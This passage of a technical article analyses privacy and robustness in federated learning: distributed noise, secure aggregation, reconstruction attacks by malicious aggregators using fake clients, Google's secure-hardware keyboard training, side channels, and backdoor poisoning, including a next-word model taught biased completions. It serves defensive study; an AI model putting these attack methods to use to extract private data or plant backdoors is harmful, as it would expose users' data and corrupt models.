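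Clients that drop out take their noise with them, which weakens the guarantee just as collusion does. If 2,000 of the 10,000 disappear, the variance in the sum falls by a fifth and ρ rises by a quarter. Designers can allow for both by choosing the smallest number m of honest clients that they expect to finish, and having each client add variance σ²C²/m. If all n clients finish, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of

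σC · √(n/m).

With n = 10,000 and m = 7,000, this is 20% more noise than necessary. With m = 1, every client adds the full amount, which is local differential privacy. The choice of m therefore sets how many other clients each client has to trust.

Protecting against clients that follow the protocol but are curious about the others takes little extra noise. Heikkilä (2024) notes in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* that the other n − 1 clients must then supply the full amount of noise, which for ten hospitals raises the standard deviation of each one's noise by about 5%. Malicious clients require a larger increase, and they may also prevent training from finishing.

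Hiding single records is also difficult because hospitals usually take many training steps between messages. One record can push the update in the same direction by up to C at each of S steps, so it can move the total by up to SC, and a simple analysis would scale up the noise to match. Previously, hospitals had to send a message after every step or give up the benefit of each other's noise in the formal guarantee. Heikkilä proves that, under some conditions, the accounting can treat each local step as if the hospitals had combined their noise at that step, even though they communicate only once per round. With few rounds, accuracy improved by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing and by about 4 points on each of two other datasets.

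A protocol that matches central noise in one round may not match the best central algorithms over a whole run. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that these algorithms need either secret random sampling or a memory of earlier noise, and that both are difficult to arrange among thousands of phones.

### Why a sum without noise is not private

Secure aggregation also works when the server adds the noise, but the server then sees the exact sum before adding it. Many researchers have assumed that this is safe against an honest-but-curious server, at least in a single round, because the other clients' updates obscure any individual client's update.

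Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. The server knew that a client had sent one of two possible updates and had to tell which from the sum of 60, 70 or 90 clients' updates. On a small model with 210 parameters, trained on census records, its error rate could be as low as 0.5% whichever update the client had sent. Ngo and colleagues note that error rates of 7% in both cases count as no privacy. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 barely improved privacy. On a model with 7,850 parameters for recognising handwritten digits, the server made fewer errors.

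The other clients' updates behave much like Gaussian noise, but there is too little of it to hide a single update when the model has many parameters. Ngo and colleagues estimate that in the two-bell-curve picture the curves are at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart, for d parameters and n other clients. For the digit model with 90 clients, that is about 19. For a keyboard model with 1.3 million parameters and 6,500 phones per round, it would be about 28. The guarantee for Google's Spanish model corresponds to 1.27. Sending the model in smaller pieces does not help, because the privacy losses of the pieces add up.

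The test favoured the attacker in some ways, since the server could simulate training on similar data and the two candidate updates were the easiest pair to tell apart among thousands of simulated ones. A server without specific candidates would learn less. However, the attack used only the first round, and a real server can combine evidence from many rounds. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from an average without needing any candidates.

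### What a malicious aggregator can still do

Secure aggregation hides an update only if the aggregator does not know the other updates in the sum, and a malicious aggregator can arrange to know them.

An aggregator can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that such attacks work for any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect. The aggregator gives everyone except the target a model that produces an update of zero, so the sum is the target's update. Distributed noise still helps, because the other clients add their shares of noise to their zero updates.

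The aggregator can also attack by altering the model that every client receives. The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* could still recover all the clients' records under secure aggregation, given enough rounds, but could not necessarily link a record to a client. The paper recommends local differential privacy as the only robust defence known to its authors. Distributed noise should also limit the attack if enough clients are honest, since each client clips its update and adds noise after training on the altered model.

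An aggregator can remove the other honest clients from a target's round by filling it with fake devices that the aggregator controls. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*. The fakes sent zeros and added no noise, so the sum contained only the target's update and the target's small share of the noise. The aggregator also altered the model's parameters so that single examples left separate traces in the update.

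| Real clients in the round, including the target | Share of the target's images the aggregator could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 or more | 0% |

(Boenisch and colleagues also give 95% for the first row in their discussion.) An isolated image still contains the target's own noise, but the altered model stores many noisy copies of the same image, up to 70 in one test, and the aggregator can average them to get a clearer one. With text, the attack often recovered the original film reviews.

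The noise also protected some examples less than others. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but an attacker reads the data from the part that belongs to a single unit of the network. If that part is large and the rest is small, clipping changes nothing and the added noise barely distorts the data.

The published reconstructions used a noise multiplier of 0.1 among 100 clients, far below the 7 that Google used for its keyboard models. In a round of 6,500 phones with σ = 7, each phone's share of the noise would be nearly nine times as large, which should make the images harder to recognise. But if all the other phones in the round were fake, a phone would still have ρ ≈ 66 from that round alone, so its formal guarantee would be meaningless.

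The attack needs access that an operator has but outsiders lack. Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google employees introduced 189 fake devices into the training of the company's keyboard models. They add that two or three employees are typically enough to approve a code change, and that an attack in only a few rounds would be hard to notice. They conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or if their devices add enough noise to protect them without anyone else's help.

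### Shuffling

A shuffler is a separate service that collects the clients' messages, removes sender identifiers, shuffles the messages and passes the batch to the aggregator. Each client randomises its message before sending it, which gives it a local guarantee of ε₀. The guarantee for the batch is stronger because the aggregator can no longer link messages to clients.

Suppose 10,000 people answer the question about party membership using two coin flips, so that ε₀ = ln 3. If the aggregator knows who sent an answer, it can guess that person's true status with 75% accuracy. After shuffling, it learns only how many people answered "Yes". The coin flips make this number vary with a standard deviation of about 43, while changing one person's true status shifts its expected value by only 0.5. Even an aggregator that knew everyone else's status would guess the remaining person's status correctly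 only about 50.2% of the time.

Shuffling's protection comes from the randomness in other people's messages, so it weakens as the local privacy parameter ε₀ grows. At ε₀ = 9, only one or two of the 10,000 answers would be wrong, which would do little to hide anyone's answer. Model updates with many parameters need a large ε₀ to be useful, so shuffling is better suited to simple statistics than to training. A message's contents may also identify its sender, for example if a weakly randomised update reveals a rare surname.

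*Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) explains that a sum always reveals less than the same messages in random order, so secure aggregation gives a stronger guarantee than shuffling for the same noise. With shuffling, the aggregator can still inspect individual messages, which secure aggregation prevents. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) adds that shuffling often loses more accuracy or requires more communication than other methods.

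Fake clients defeat shuffling too, because an aggregator that wrote all the other messages can pick out the target's, so the target has only its local guarantee. At ε₀ = ln 3, that guarantee still gives meaningful protection, which a client's small share of distributed noise would not. Clients also have to trust that the shuffler and the aggregator do not collude.

### Secure hardware and Google's 2026 system

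A trusted execution environment is secure hardware that runs software without letting the computer's owner see what it is doing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version in AMD's server chips, which protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host software never holds, and it detects tampering. For remote attestation, it also signs a measurement of the code the machine started with. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the measurement with published software.

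In October 2026, Google announced that it had replaced its earlier system for training keyboard models with one that uses chips of this kind from AMD and Intel. Daly and colleagues describe how data moves through the new system.

1. Google's developers write the training run as a Python program. They put the program into an access policy, together with fingerprints of the software that may run it, and publish the policy in a public log.
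2. A key service, which itself runs in secure hardware, creates an encryption key. Each phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them once.
4. When training starts, the key service checks which code each machine is running. It gives decryption keys only to machines that match the policy.
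5. Those machines compute and clip the updates and add correlated noise.
6. Google receives the noisy models, and the key service records each release to prevent repeats of a round.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the public log stops an operator from showing different policies to different phones. Outsiders can read the program and check how it clips the updates, adds noise and limits the privacy budget, which one published example caps at ρ = 0.58. The keys also expire, after which no machine can decrypt the uploads, but outsiders cannot verify that the key service follows the expiry schedule.

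Fake clients no longer weaken the guarantee, because the program inside the secure hardware adds the full amount of noise itself. Even if every other upload in a round were fake, the noise would be large enough to hide the real one. Eichner and colleagues made this a design requirement, and it is the main advantage over secure aggregation. Google can also use correlated noise, which is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

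### More devices, less noise and faster training

In the earlier system, a phone had to be available when the server needed it and stay available until it finished training. For a Japanese language model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. In the new system, phones only have to upload their data. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

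The wider spacing between a device's contributions also reduces the noise needed. For an English model with 5,000 rounds and a budget of ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

Google then compared English models in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system did about as well as the production model on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. The ε values in the table are computed from ρ with the same formula as for the Spanish model, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

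| | Earlier system | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Best possible accuracy when guessing whether a device took part | 71% | 63% |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The budget is three times smaller in ρ but only about 1.8 times smaller in ε, because ε depends mostly on the square root of ρ at these values. The 0.641 is adjusted to the same noise method as the new model, so improvements in that method do not affect the comparison.

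Google can currently see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, which rules out amplification by sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the selection, which might allow amplification, for example by having the program request more uploads than it needs. The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may require secure hardware with graphics processors.

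### Trust moves to the chip makers

Phones in the new system upload their training examples, whereas in the earlier one they sent only updates. Federated learning originally meant training on data that never leaves its owner's device, so the new system is federated only in a looser sense. In 2024, Google researchers proposed defining federated learning by the owner's control over who may use the data and for what, rather than by where the computation happens.

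The change makes a failure more serious. Someone who breaks secure aggregation obtains an update, from which they may or may not be able to reconstruct text, whereas someone who breaks the secure hardware or steals a decryption key can read the text directly.

Clients now rely on AMD and Intel to build working chips and to sign measurements only for genuine ones. Eichner and colleagues see this as dividing trust between the chip maker and the operator, since the privacy claims hold if either the hardware works or nobody at the operator exploits its flaws. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues accordingly assume that the two do not cooperate. This seems a weaker assumption than trusting one company with everything, but it requires outsiders to read the published code and watch the log.

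The 2024 design excluded attacks that need physical access to the machines, on the grounds that these require great sophistication and have no known remedy. It also excluded processor flaws and side channels, which are traces that a computation leaves outside its protected memory. These exclusions matter most if the operator runs its own data centre, because the party that clients are trying not to trust then has physical access to the machines.

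### Leaks around the hardware

In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google (2026) found that an insider could use side channels to get around the differential privacy guarantee of their own platform. They studied statistical queries, in which several machines each count part of the data and send encrypted partial counts to another machine that adds the noise.

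In one attack, the attacker learns about a person's data from the length of an encrypted message, without decrypting it. Suppose the query counts people by app and phone type. The attacker uploads fake data for five apps on Android, so that the partial count already contains those groups, and adds one real person's data. In an early version of the software, the message was 190 bytes if that person used Reddit on Android and 217 bytes if they used Reddit on an iPhone.

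The other attack measures memory use. The table that holds the counts requests more memory whenever it reaches certain sizes. An attacker can fill it with fake groups to just below one of those sizes, then watch whether the target's data triggers another request. Standard monitoring tools on the host computer show the increase in memory use without interfering with the protected machine.

Differential privacy can also limit these leaks. Google now pads messages by a random amount, so that their length reveals only limited information about any person. The padding is relatively small when there are many groups. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose making the table grow at random sizes.

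They list four other side channels as open problems, including message timing and memory access patterns. On AMD's chips, an attacker with full control of the host can force the machine to reveal which memory pages it requests. The attacker can also see whether the data at a memory location has changed, because the same data in the same place always has the same encrypted form. These channels could matter for training language models, since the parts of the word table that a program reads depend on what people typed. Their experiments did not cover training, so it is unclear how much an insider could learn from Google's keyboard system through these channels.

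### Clients as auditors

Correlated noise creates another problem for secure hardware, because the program has to store the noise from earlier rounds and a record of which clients took part. If the program can save its memory and continue after a crash, the operator may also be able to run two copies from the same point. Takagi and Hasegawa describe how a malicious server could exploit this. The server runs one copy with the target's update and zeros from clients it controls, and the other with zeros only. Both copies add the same noise, so subtracting one result from the other gives the target's exact update.

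Google's key service prevents this by keeping the record of past releases in the memory of several secure machines that must agree on every change. If the operator restarts them all to erase the record, the decryption keys disappear too. According to Takagi and Hasegawa, such systems can't recover if most of the machines crash, and they require a lot of code in the secure area, where any bug could be serious.

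Their alternative uses a small secure module, with clients as auditors. The module signs a record of each round, linked to the previous record, and randomly picks the clients that will audit the next round. Those clients check that the module is running the right software and that they have not already approved a round based on the same record. The module adds up the updates only after enough auditors have signed. A second copy of the module would need its own approval for the same record, which honest auditors would refuse.

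The scheme works if honest clients are a large enough majority of the auditors. For 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds, with 10% of clients corrupt and 10% dropping out, 129 auditors per round keep the probability that the protection fails during the whole run below 10⁻⁸. The run then needs about 1.3 million audits, or one for every eight clients. For each audit, a client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes. The required number of auditors rises quickly if many clients are unreachable, because a server can then offer a candidate pool with a larger share of corrupt clients.

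The audits protect against a server that manipulates the program's memory of past rounds, but they depend on the secure hardware working. Takagi and Hasegawa built their prototype on Intel chips and left side channels out of their threat model. The scheme also needs a trusted registry of client keys that limits the share of corrupt clients. Without one, an operator could register millions of fake clients and have them approve whatever it likes.

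## How clipping and noise limit poisoned updates

An aggregator can run fake clients to read other people's data, but dishonest clients can also act on their own and change what the model learns. Differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the trained model, so it also limits how much one client can poison it. This holds only if the clipping and noise also apply to the dishonest client's update, which depends on who performs them.

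### How one client plants a backdoor

Backdoors are hard to notice because the model keeps doing its real task well. Naseri and colleagues, for example, had a dishonest client teach an image classifier to label red cars as cats. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time, while accuracy on the real task fell only from 88% to 84%.

Averaging dilutes each client's update. In a round with 24 clients of equal weight, a client that sends the change v moves the model by v/24. An attacker can compensate by sending 24v. Late in training the honest updates are small, so this makes the new model almost exactly the one the attacker wanted.

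Clipping cancels the multiplication. With C = 1, the attacker moves the average by at most 1/24, however large its update was. But it can push in the same direction every time it takes part. After R rounds its total push on the sum is at most RC, while independent noise in that direction has grown to a standard deviation of σC√R. Measured in standard deviations of noise, the push is

√R / σ,

and k attackers together can push k times as far. With σ = 2.5, one attacker reaches 1.3 standard deviations after 10 rounds and 6.9 after 300. The same quantity, √(2ρ), is the distance between the two bell curves that an observer has to tell apart when guessing whether a client took part. A client's influence on the model and the privacy it loses therefore rise and fall together.

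### From a privacy guarantee to a cap on poisoning

The cap follows from the definition of differential privacy in a few steps. Suppose a training run has a client-level guarantee of (ε, δ), and some bad outcome has probability p when only honest clients take part. Now one dishonest client joins. The two groups of clients are neighbours, so the probability of the bad outcome is at most e^ε · p + δ. A second dishonest client multiplies this by e^ε again and adds another δ. With k dishonest clients, the probability is at most

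e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Group privacy applies to k attackers just as it does to the phones of one family. The guarantee holds even if the attackers train on false data, coordinate, or invent their updates, because the sensitivity calculation covers every update within the clipping bound.

For p = 1% and ε = 1, with δ small enough to ignore, the caps are as follows.

| Dishonest clients | Highest possible probability of the bad outcome |
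|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No limit, since the formula gives 148% |

The inequality also holds for averages. If a backdoor trigger makes honestly trained models misclassify 1% of test images on average, two attackers can raise that average to at most 7.4%.

An attacker may take over existing clients instead of adding new ones. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a client, each takeover counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the cap for two clients rises from 7.4% to 55%.

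The argument gives little or no limit at the privacy budgets of deployed systems. Google's first Spanish keyboard model had ε ≈ 9.4, and at that value the formula gives no limit even with one dishonest phone. The two-bell-curve picture gives a tighter limit for Gaussian noise. At ρ = 0.81, the probability of an outcome can rise from 1% to at most 15% with one dishonest phone, 59% with two and 93% with three. Developers of a model with hundreds of millions of users should expect more than three dishonest phones.

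### Certificates against any attack

Xie and colleagues turned this argument into two kinds of certificate, which they call certified prediction and certified attack inefficacy. Both hold for any attack by up to k clients.

Certified prediction guarantees that poisoning does not change the model's answer for a particular input. Training is random, so the certificate concerns the average confidence over many possible training runs. Let p₁ be the average confidence in the most likely answer and p₂ the confidence in the runner-up, both without attackers. One attacker can lower p₁ to no less than e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) and raise p₂ to no more than e^ε · p₂ + δ. The answer stays the same if the first number is still larger, which means

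p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

For several attackers, Xie and colleagues combine this with group privacy and show that the answer is safe against any number of attackers below

K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[ (p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

With p₁ = 95%, p₂ = 5%, ε = 0.63 and a negligible δ, K is about 2.3, so the answer withstands two attackers.

A smaller ε raises K if the confidences p₁ and p₂ stay the same. But it also requires more noise, which brings p₁ and p₂ closer together, so an intermediate ε works best. In tests with 200 clients on telling handwritten zeros from ones, the largest certified number of attackers was about four, at ε ≈ 0.63, and accuracy without attackers was 97%. The best ε was lower for harder tasks, about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy and the certified number of attackers also fell when clients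 had very different data.

Xie and colleagues used δ = 0.0029, which limited their result on digits. With that value and ε = 0.63, even a perfectly confident model would give K ≈ 4.5. This δ is also a weak privacy setting for 200 clients.

Certified attack inefficacy puts a lower bound on the attacker's average loss, which is high when the attack fails. With a negligible δ, k attackers can reduce this loss to no less than e^(−kε) times its value under honest training. At ε = 0.63, two attackers could not cut their loss below 28% of that value. Stronger privacy always strengthens this certificate, because it does not also depend on how confident the model is in its predictions.

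Both certificates also exist for record-level guarantees, where k counts poisoned records. Xie and colleagues estimate that, at ε ≈ 0.4 on the digits, a client-level guarantee can certify robustness to about 1,250 poisoned records concentrated in a handful of clients. In a test with ten clients, a record-level guarantee with the same ε certified robustness to about 12.

Certified prediction requires training many models, and the total privacy loss grows because each one uses the clients' data again. Xie and colleagues trained up to 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences. Their certificate for four attackers on the aeroplane and bird pictures, at a confidence level of 80%, had a total ε of 10.15, about 70 times that of a single model. The certificate also applies to the averaged answer of many models, but most operators release only one.

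When there were many attackers, the models resisted attacks better than the certificates guarantee. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected with clipping. With 2 to 10 attackers, the method was about as accurate as, and sometimes more accurate than, six aggregation rules designed to resist dishonest clients.

### Who clips the attacker's update

The certificates cover a poisoned run only if the clipping and noise apply to the attacker's update.

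Under central differential privacy, the aggregator can clip every client's update and add noise to the sum, and a dishonest client cannot avoid either step. Xie and colleagues assume a trusted server of this kind for their client-level certificates. The server must also limit how often each client takes part. In Google's earlier keyboard system, the timer that limited participation ran on the phone, so a dishonest client could ignore it and influence the model in many more rounds than the accounting allows.

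Secure aggregation makes clipping harder to enforce, because the aggregator cannot see individual updates. Each client has to clip its own update, and a dishonest client can skip that step. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact about its update without revealing the update, can enforce a length limit efficiently. In Google's newer system, the program inside the secure hardware does the clipping.

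If clients add the noise, whether to hide one record or a whole update, dishonest clients can leave it out. For their record-level certificates, Xie and colleagues assume that attackers falsify their data but still run the training program correctly. They argue that this is realistic because phones usually run a program that the operator wrote. The assumption fits a user who types false text into an ordinary app, but not someone who controls the device completely and can replace the program.

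### The experiments of Naseri and colleagues

The claim that local noise defends against poisoning rests largely on experiments that Naseri and colleagues published at a security conference in 2022. They compared local and central noise on four tasks. As in their privacy tests, the local noise gave only a record-level guarantee, while the central noise gave a client-level one.

Each task had its own backdoor.

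- Handwritten digits: 2,400 clients held 100 images each, and 24 took part per round. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image as 0.
- Small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset): 100 clients held 500 images each, and ten took part per round. The attacker labelled red cars as cats.
- Reddit comments: 51,548 users trained a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters. The attacker taught it to complete three sentences about London with chosen words, for instance "people in London are aggressive".
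- Tweets: 660,120 accounts trained a model to recognise positive and negative messages. The attacker taught it to treat any tweet with "I feel great" as negative.

One client in each round was an attacker, and training lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the backdoor's success rate followed by accuracy on the real task. The Reddit success rates are averages over the three sentences. The figures for both kinds of noise use the strictest privacy budget tested, with ε between 1.2 and 3.

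| Defence | Digits | Photographs | Reddit | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 92% | 90% / 84% | 81% / 19% | 95% / 80% |
| Clipping alone | 37% / 90% | 26% / 84% | 64% / 20% | 43% / 80% |
| Record-level noise on the clients | 10% / 62% | 10% / 67% | 48% / 15% | 20% / 58% |
| Client-level noise at the server | 6% / 78% | 8% / 78% | 43% / 16% | 15% / 55% |

Both kinds of noise limited poisoned updates better than clipping alone on every task, and the server's noise was slightly more effective than the clients'. On the digits, with ε = 3 for both, accuracy on the main task fell by 30 percentage points with record-level noise and by 14 with client-level noise. (One sentence in the paper gives the record-level accuracy as 69% instead of 62%.) The first ε applies to individual records and the second to whole clients, so equal values do not mean equal protection.

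Noise compares less favourably with clipping than the table suggests. On the digits, the 37% for clipping alone comes from a clipping bound of 5, but the result with server noise used a bound of 3. At a bound of 3, clipping alone reduced the backdoor to 7% and kept accuracy around 90%. Adding the server's noise lowered the backdoor by one more point and accuracy by about 12 points. At a bound of 5, the server's noise with ε = 8 left the backdoor at 38%, no better than clipping alone.

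Noise did help on the photographs and the Reddit comments, where the bound was 10. It reduced backdoor accuracy from 26% to 8% on the photographs and from 64% to 43% on Reddit. Naseri and colleagues also tried clipping with a small amount of noise, which reduced backdoor accuracy to 16% on the digits and 14% on the photographs. Noise can therefore weaken a backdoor even when there is too little of it to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

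The protection shrank quickly as ε grew. With record-level noise, the backdoor succeeded 47% of the time on the digits at ε = 7.5 and 43% of the time on the photographs at ε = 7. With the server's noise at ε = 6, it succeeded 48% of the time on the photographs. Values of ε this large are common in deep learning.

The e^(kε) argument does not explain the good results at ε = 3, because it allows one attacker to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by 20. That figure also assumes clients are selected at random, whereas an attacker was present in every round. The record-level guarantee does not explain the results either, since the attacker could poison all of its images. The protection was measured only against these particular attacks, and a better attacker might overcome it.

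### What happened when attackers skipped the noise

Naseri and colleagues then increased the number of attackers. For the digits, they used 100 clients with 2,400 images each, and every client took part in every round. With 30 attackers and record-level noise on every client, including the attackers, the backdoor's success fell from 97% to 35% and accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. With 10 attackers, the server's noise reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%.

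When the attackers left out the noise and the honest clients kept it, the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. With 30 attackers, accuracy also fell from about 96% to 76% on the digits and from 90% to 73% on the photographs.

Naseri and colleagues explain that DP-SGD restricts the models an honest client can reach, so a client that ignores it has more influence on the average. Their algorithm, which adds noise on the clients, also does not clip updates at the server, so nothing limits the length of a dishonest update. They conclude that the defence works only if attackers can change their data but not the software on their devices.

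### Protection against inference attacks

The same paper tested whether these defences protect privacy. Its membership inference tests with four clients used photographs, shopping records and hospital discharge records. An attacker among the clients guessed correctly 62% to 75% of the time without a defence, and 52% to 58% with either kind of noise. Clipping alone changed the results by at most one percentage point, so it can weaken a backdoor considerably while doing almost nothing for privacy.

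The server is a stronger attacker because it can study one client's updates separately. Its best attack reached 91% on the photographs, and record-level noise reduced this to 53%. The reductions were smaller for shopping records (82% to 62%) and hospital records (71% to 59%). Both kinds of noise lowered the models' accuracy, from 82% to 68% or 69% on the photographs and from 56% to 48% or 45% on the hospital records.

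Neither record-level noise nor the server's noise prevented property inference, where the attacker learns something about a client's data as a whole. The clients trained a model to recognise gender in photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to learn the race of the people in another client's photographs. Naseri and colleagues scored the attack on how reliably it ranked batches with the property above batches without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With five clients, the attack scored 0.97 without a defence, 0.95 with record-level noise and 0.94 with the server's noise.

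A client-level guarantee covers facts of this kind, unlike a record-level one, but the test used ε = 8.1, which lets probabilities change by a factor of about 3,300. At ε = 4.7, accuracy on the gender task fell from 90% to 59%, too low to be useful. Adding clients helped more than adding noise. With 30 clients, the attack was no better than guessing even without a defence.

### Later tests

Before the experiments of Naseri and colleagues, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had reported that a backdoor survived client-level clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Stronger settings stopped it but also greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a newer backdoor.

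Clipping alone has done little to stop attackers who know about it. Fenaux and colleagues tested a single dishonest client among 20 on CIFAR-10. The client scaled its update to exactly the permitted length, and its backdoor worked 90% of the time, compared with close to 100% without a defence, while the model kept 88% accuracy. They found that any bound loose enough for useful training left the model similarly vulnerable. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a bound of 5 also had almost no effect on eight attackers who worked independently, each with a different backdoor.

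These results don't contradict the e^(kε) argument, because clipping without noise provides no differential privacy. But they weaken the most encouraging result for clipping in the experiments of Naseri and colleagues, the drop to 7% on the digits. An attacker that takes part in every round can still move the model far over time, even if each of its updates is clipped.

Two later papers test record-level noise on the clients and find much less protection. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and ε = 5. The table shows the backdoor's success rate when the server used no other defence.

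| Attackers among 30 clients | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 89% |
| 4 | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 97% | nearly 100% |

The first row is in line with the 47% that Naseri and colleagues found for one attacker among 24 at ε = 7.5. The other rows show that a few more attackers can overcome the noise even if they add it to their own updates.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked the same local algorithm, aiming instead to ruin the model altogether. Two dishonest clients out of 20 raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 5% to 85% while clipping and adding noise as prescribed. When they skipped both steps, the error rate reached 89%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

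These privacy settings were weak (ε = 13 on the digits and 85 on CIFAR-10), so the noise had less chance to help than at ε = 3. But the small difference between 85% and 89% suggests that forcing attackers to run the prescribed software would not be enough at such settings. Operators could add a filter for suspicious updates, although the noise can also hide attackers from it.

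## Why noise added on clients can make manipulation easier

Noise that clients add themselves can give a dishonest client more influence than it would have without any privacy protection. The aggregator has to magnify the weak signal in the messages, which also magnifies false messages. The noise also makes honest messages vary so much that poisoned ones no longer stand out.

### Magnified lies in a yes-or-no survey

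The coin-flip survey about party membership shows the effect. The pollster estimates the share of members as 2(Y − 0.25), so each extra "Yes" counts double. In a survey of n people, someone who ignores the coins and answers "Yes" can raise the estimate by 2/n. A non-member who pretends to be a member but flips the coins as instructed raises it by only 1/n on average.

Cheu and colleagues trace this vulnerability to the definition of local differential privacy, which requires each message to be almost independent of the data. Even a large change in the data therefore hardly changes the messages. To detect the change, the aggregator has to react strongly to small differences in the messages, and a few false messages can produce such a difference.

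In their example, each user holds the value +1 or −1 and the aggregator estimates the average. A user sends the true value with probability (1 + a)/2 and the opposite value otherwise. With a = 0.1, 55% of the messages are true and ε is about 0.2. The average message is then only a tenth of the average value, so the aggregator multiplies by 10. If k of the n users replace a −1 with a +1, the estimate rises by

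2k/(an).

If 100 of 10,000 users falsify their messages, they shift the estimate by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. If they lie only about their data and then randomise honestly, they shift it by 0.02 on average. The estimate already has a random error of about 0.1, which hides the smaller shift but not the larger one. Both figures assume that all 100 users turn a −1 into a +1. If half of them already had a +1, both shifts halve.

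For any ε, the multiplier is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table shows how far 1% of users can shift the estimate.

| ε | Share of true messages | Multiplier | Shift from false messages | Shift from false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.1 | 0.022 | 0.02 |

Stricter privacy therefore makes manipulation easier. For a single yes-or-no answer, the extra influence has nearly vanished at ε = 3.

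### Why a better protocol cannot remove the problem

Suppose that a = 0.1 and that 10,000 users are evenly split between +1 and −1, but 100 of them always send +1. The other 9,900 send +1 about 4,950 times, so the aggregator receives about 5,050 messages of +1. It would receive about the same number from 10,000 honest users of whom 55% hold +1. The messages look alike in both cases, so the aggregator cannot tell which case it faces, however it analyzes them.

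This argument extends to every protocol for yes-or-no data in which each user sends one private message. Any such message has the same distribution as a randomised response followed by processing that does not use the data. An attacker can therefore choose the randomised response that helps it most and do the processing itself. Cheu and colleagues prove their bound for at least 931 users, of whom at most an eighth are dishonest.

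### Gradients, word counts and the breaking point

Their bounds also cover gradients, which they model as vectors of length at most 1. Let η = k/n be the dishonest fraction of the clients and d the number of parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between the estimated and the true average is about

√(d/n)/ε + η/ε.

The term √(d/n)/ε is the error when all clients are honest, and η/ε is the error that manipulation can add. Clients that lied only about their data would add about η. No protocol with one message per client can guarantee less than η/ε, and a known protocol comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

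If the fraction of dishonest clients reaches about ε, the aggregator can learn nothing useful, because the error is then as large as the largest possible average. At ε = 0.1, this is roughly one client in ten. Word counts are easier to corrupt because the damage also grows with the square root of the number of possible words. With a dictionary of 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, around 0.1% of clients can make the counts useless.

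For large models, the manipulation error η/ε can be smaller than the error from honest clients' noise. It is larger only if more than √(nd) clients are dishonest, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 clients and a million parameters, that would take more than 100,000 dishonest clients, ten times the total number. However, the honest noise is spread over a million directions and partly cancels over many rounds, while attackers can push in the same direction every round.

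### A lower bound that also covers repeated training

Training sends many messages per client, which the bounds above do not cover. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, allow any number of messages. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, restate the result for clients that each protect a single input. The squared error of the average is then at least on the order of

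η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG²,

again without constants and logarithmic factors.

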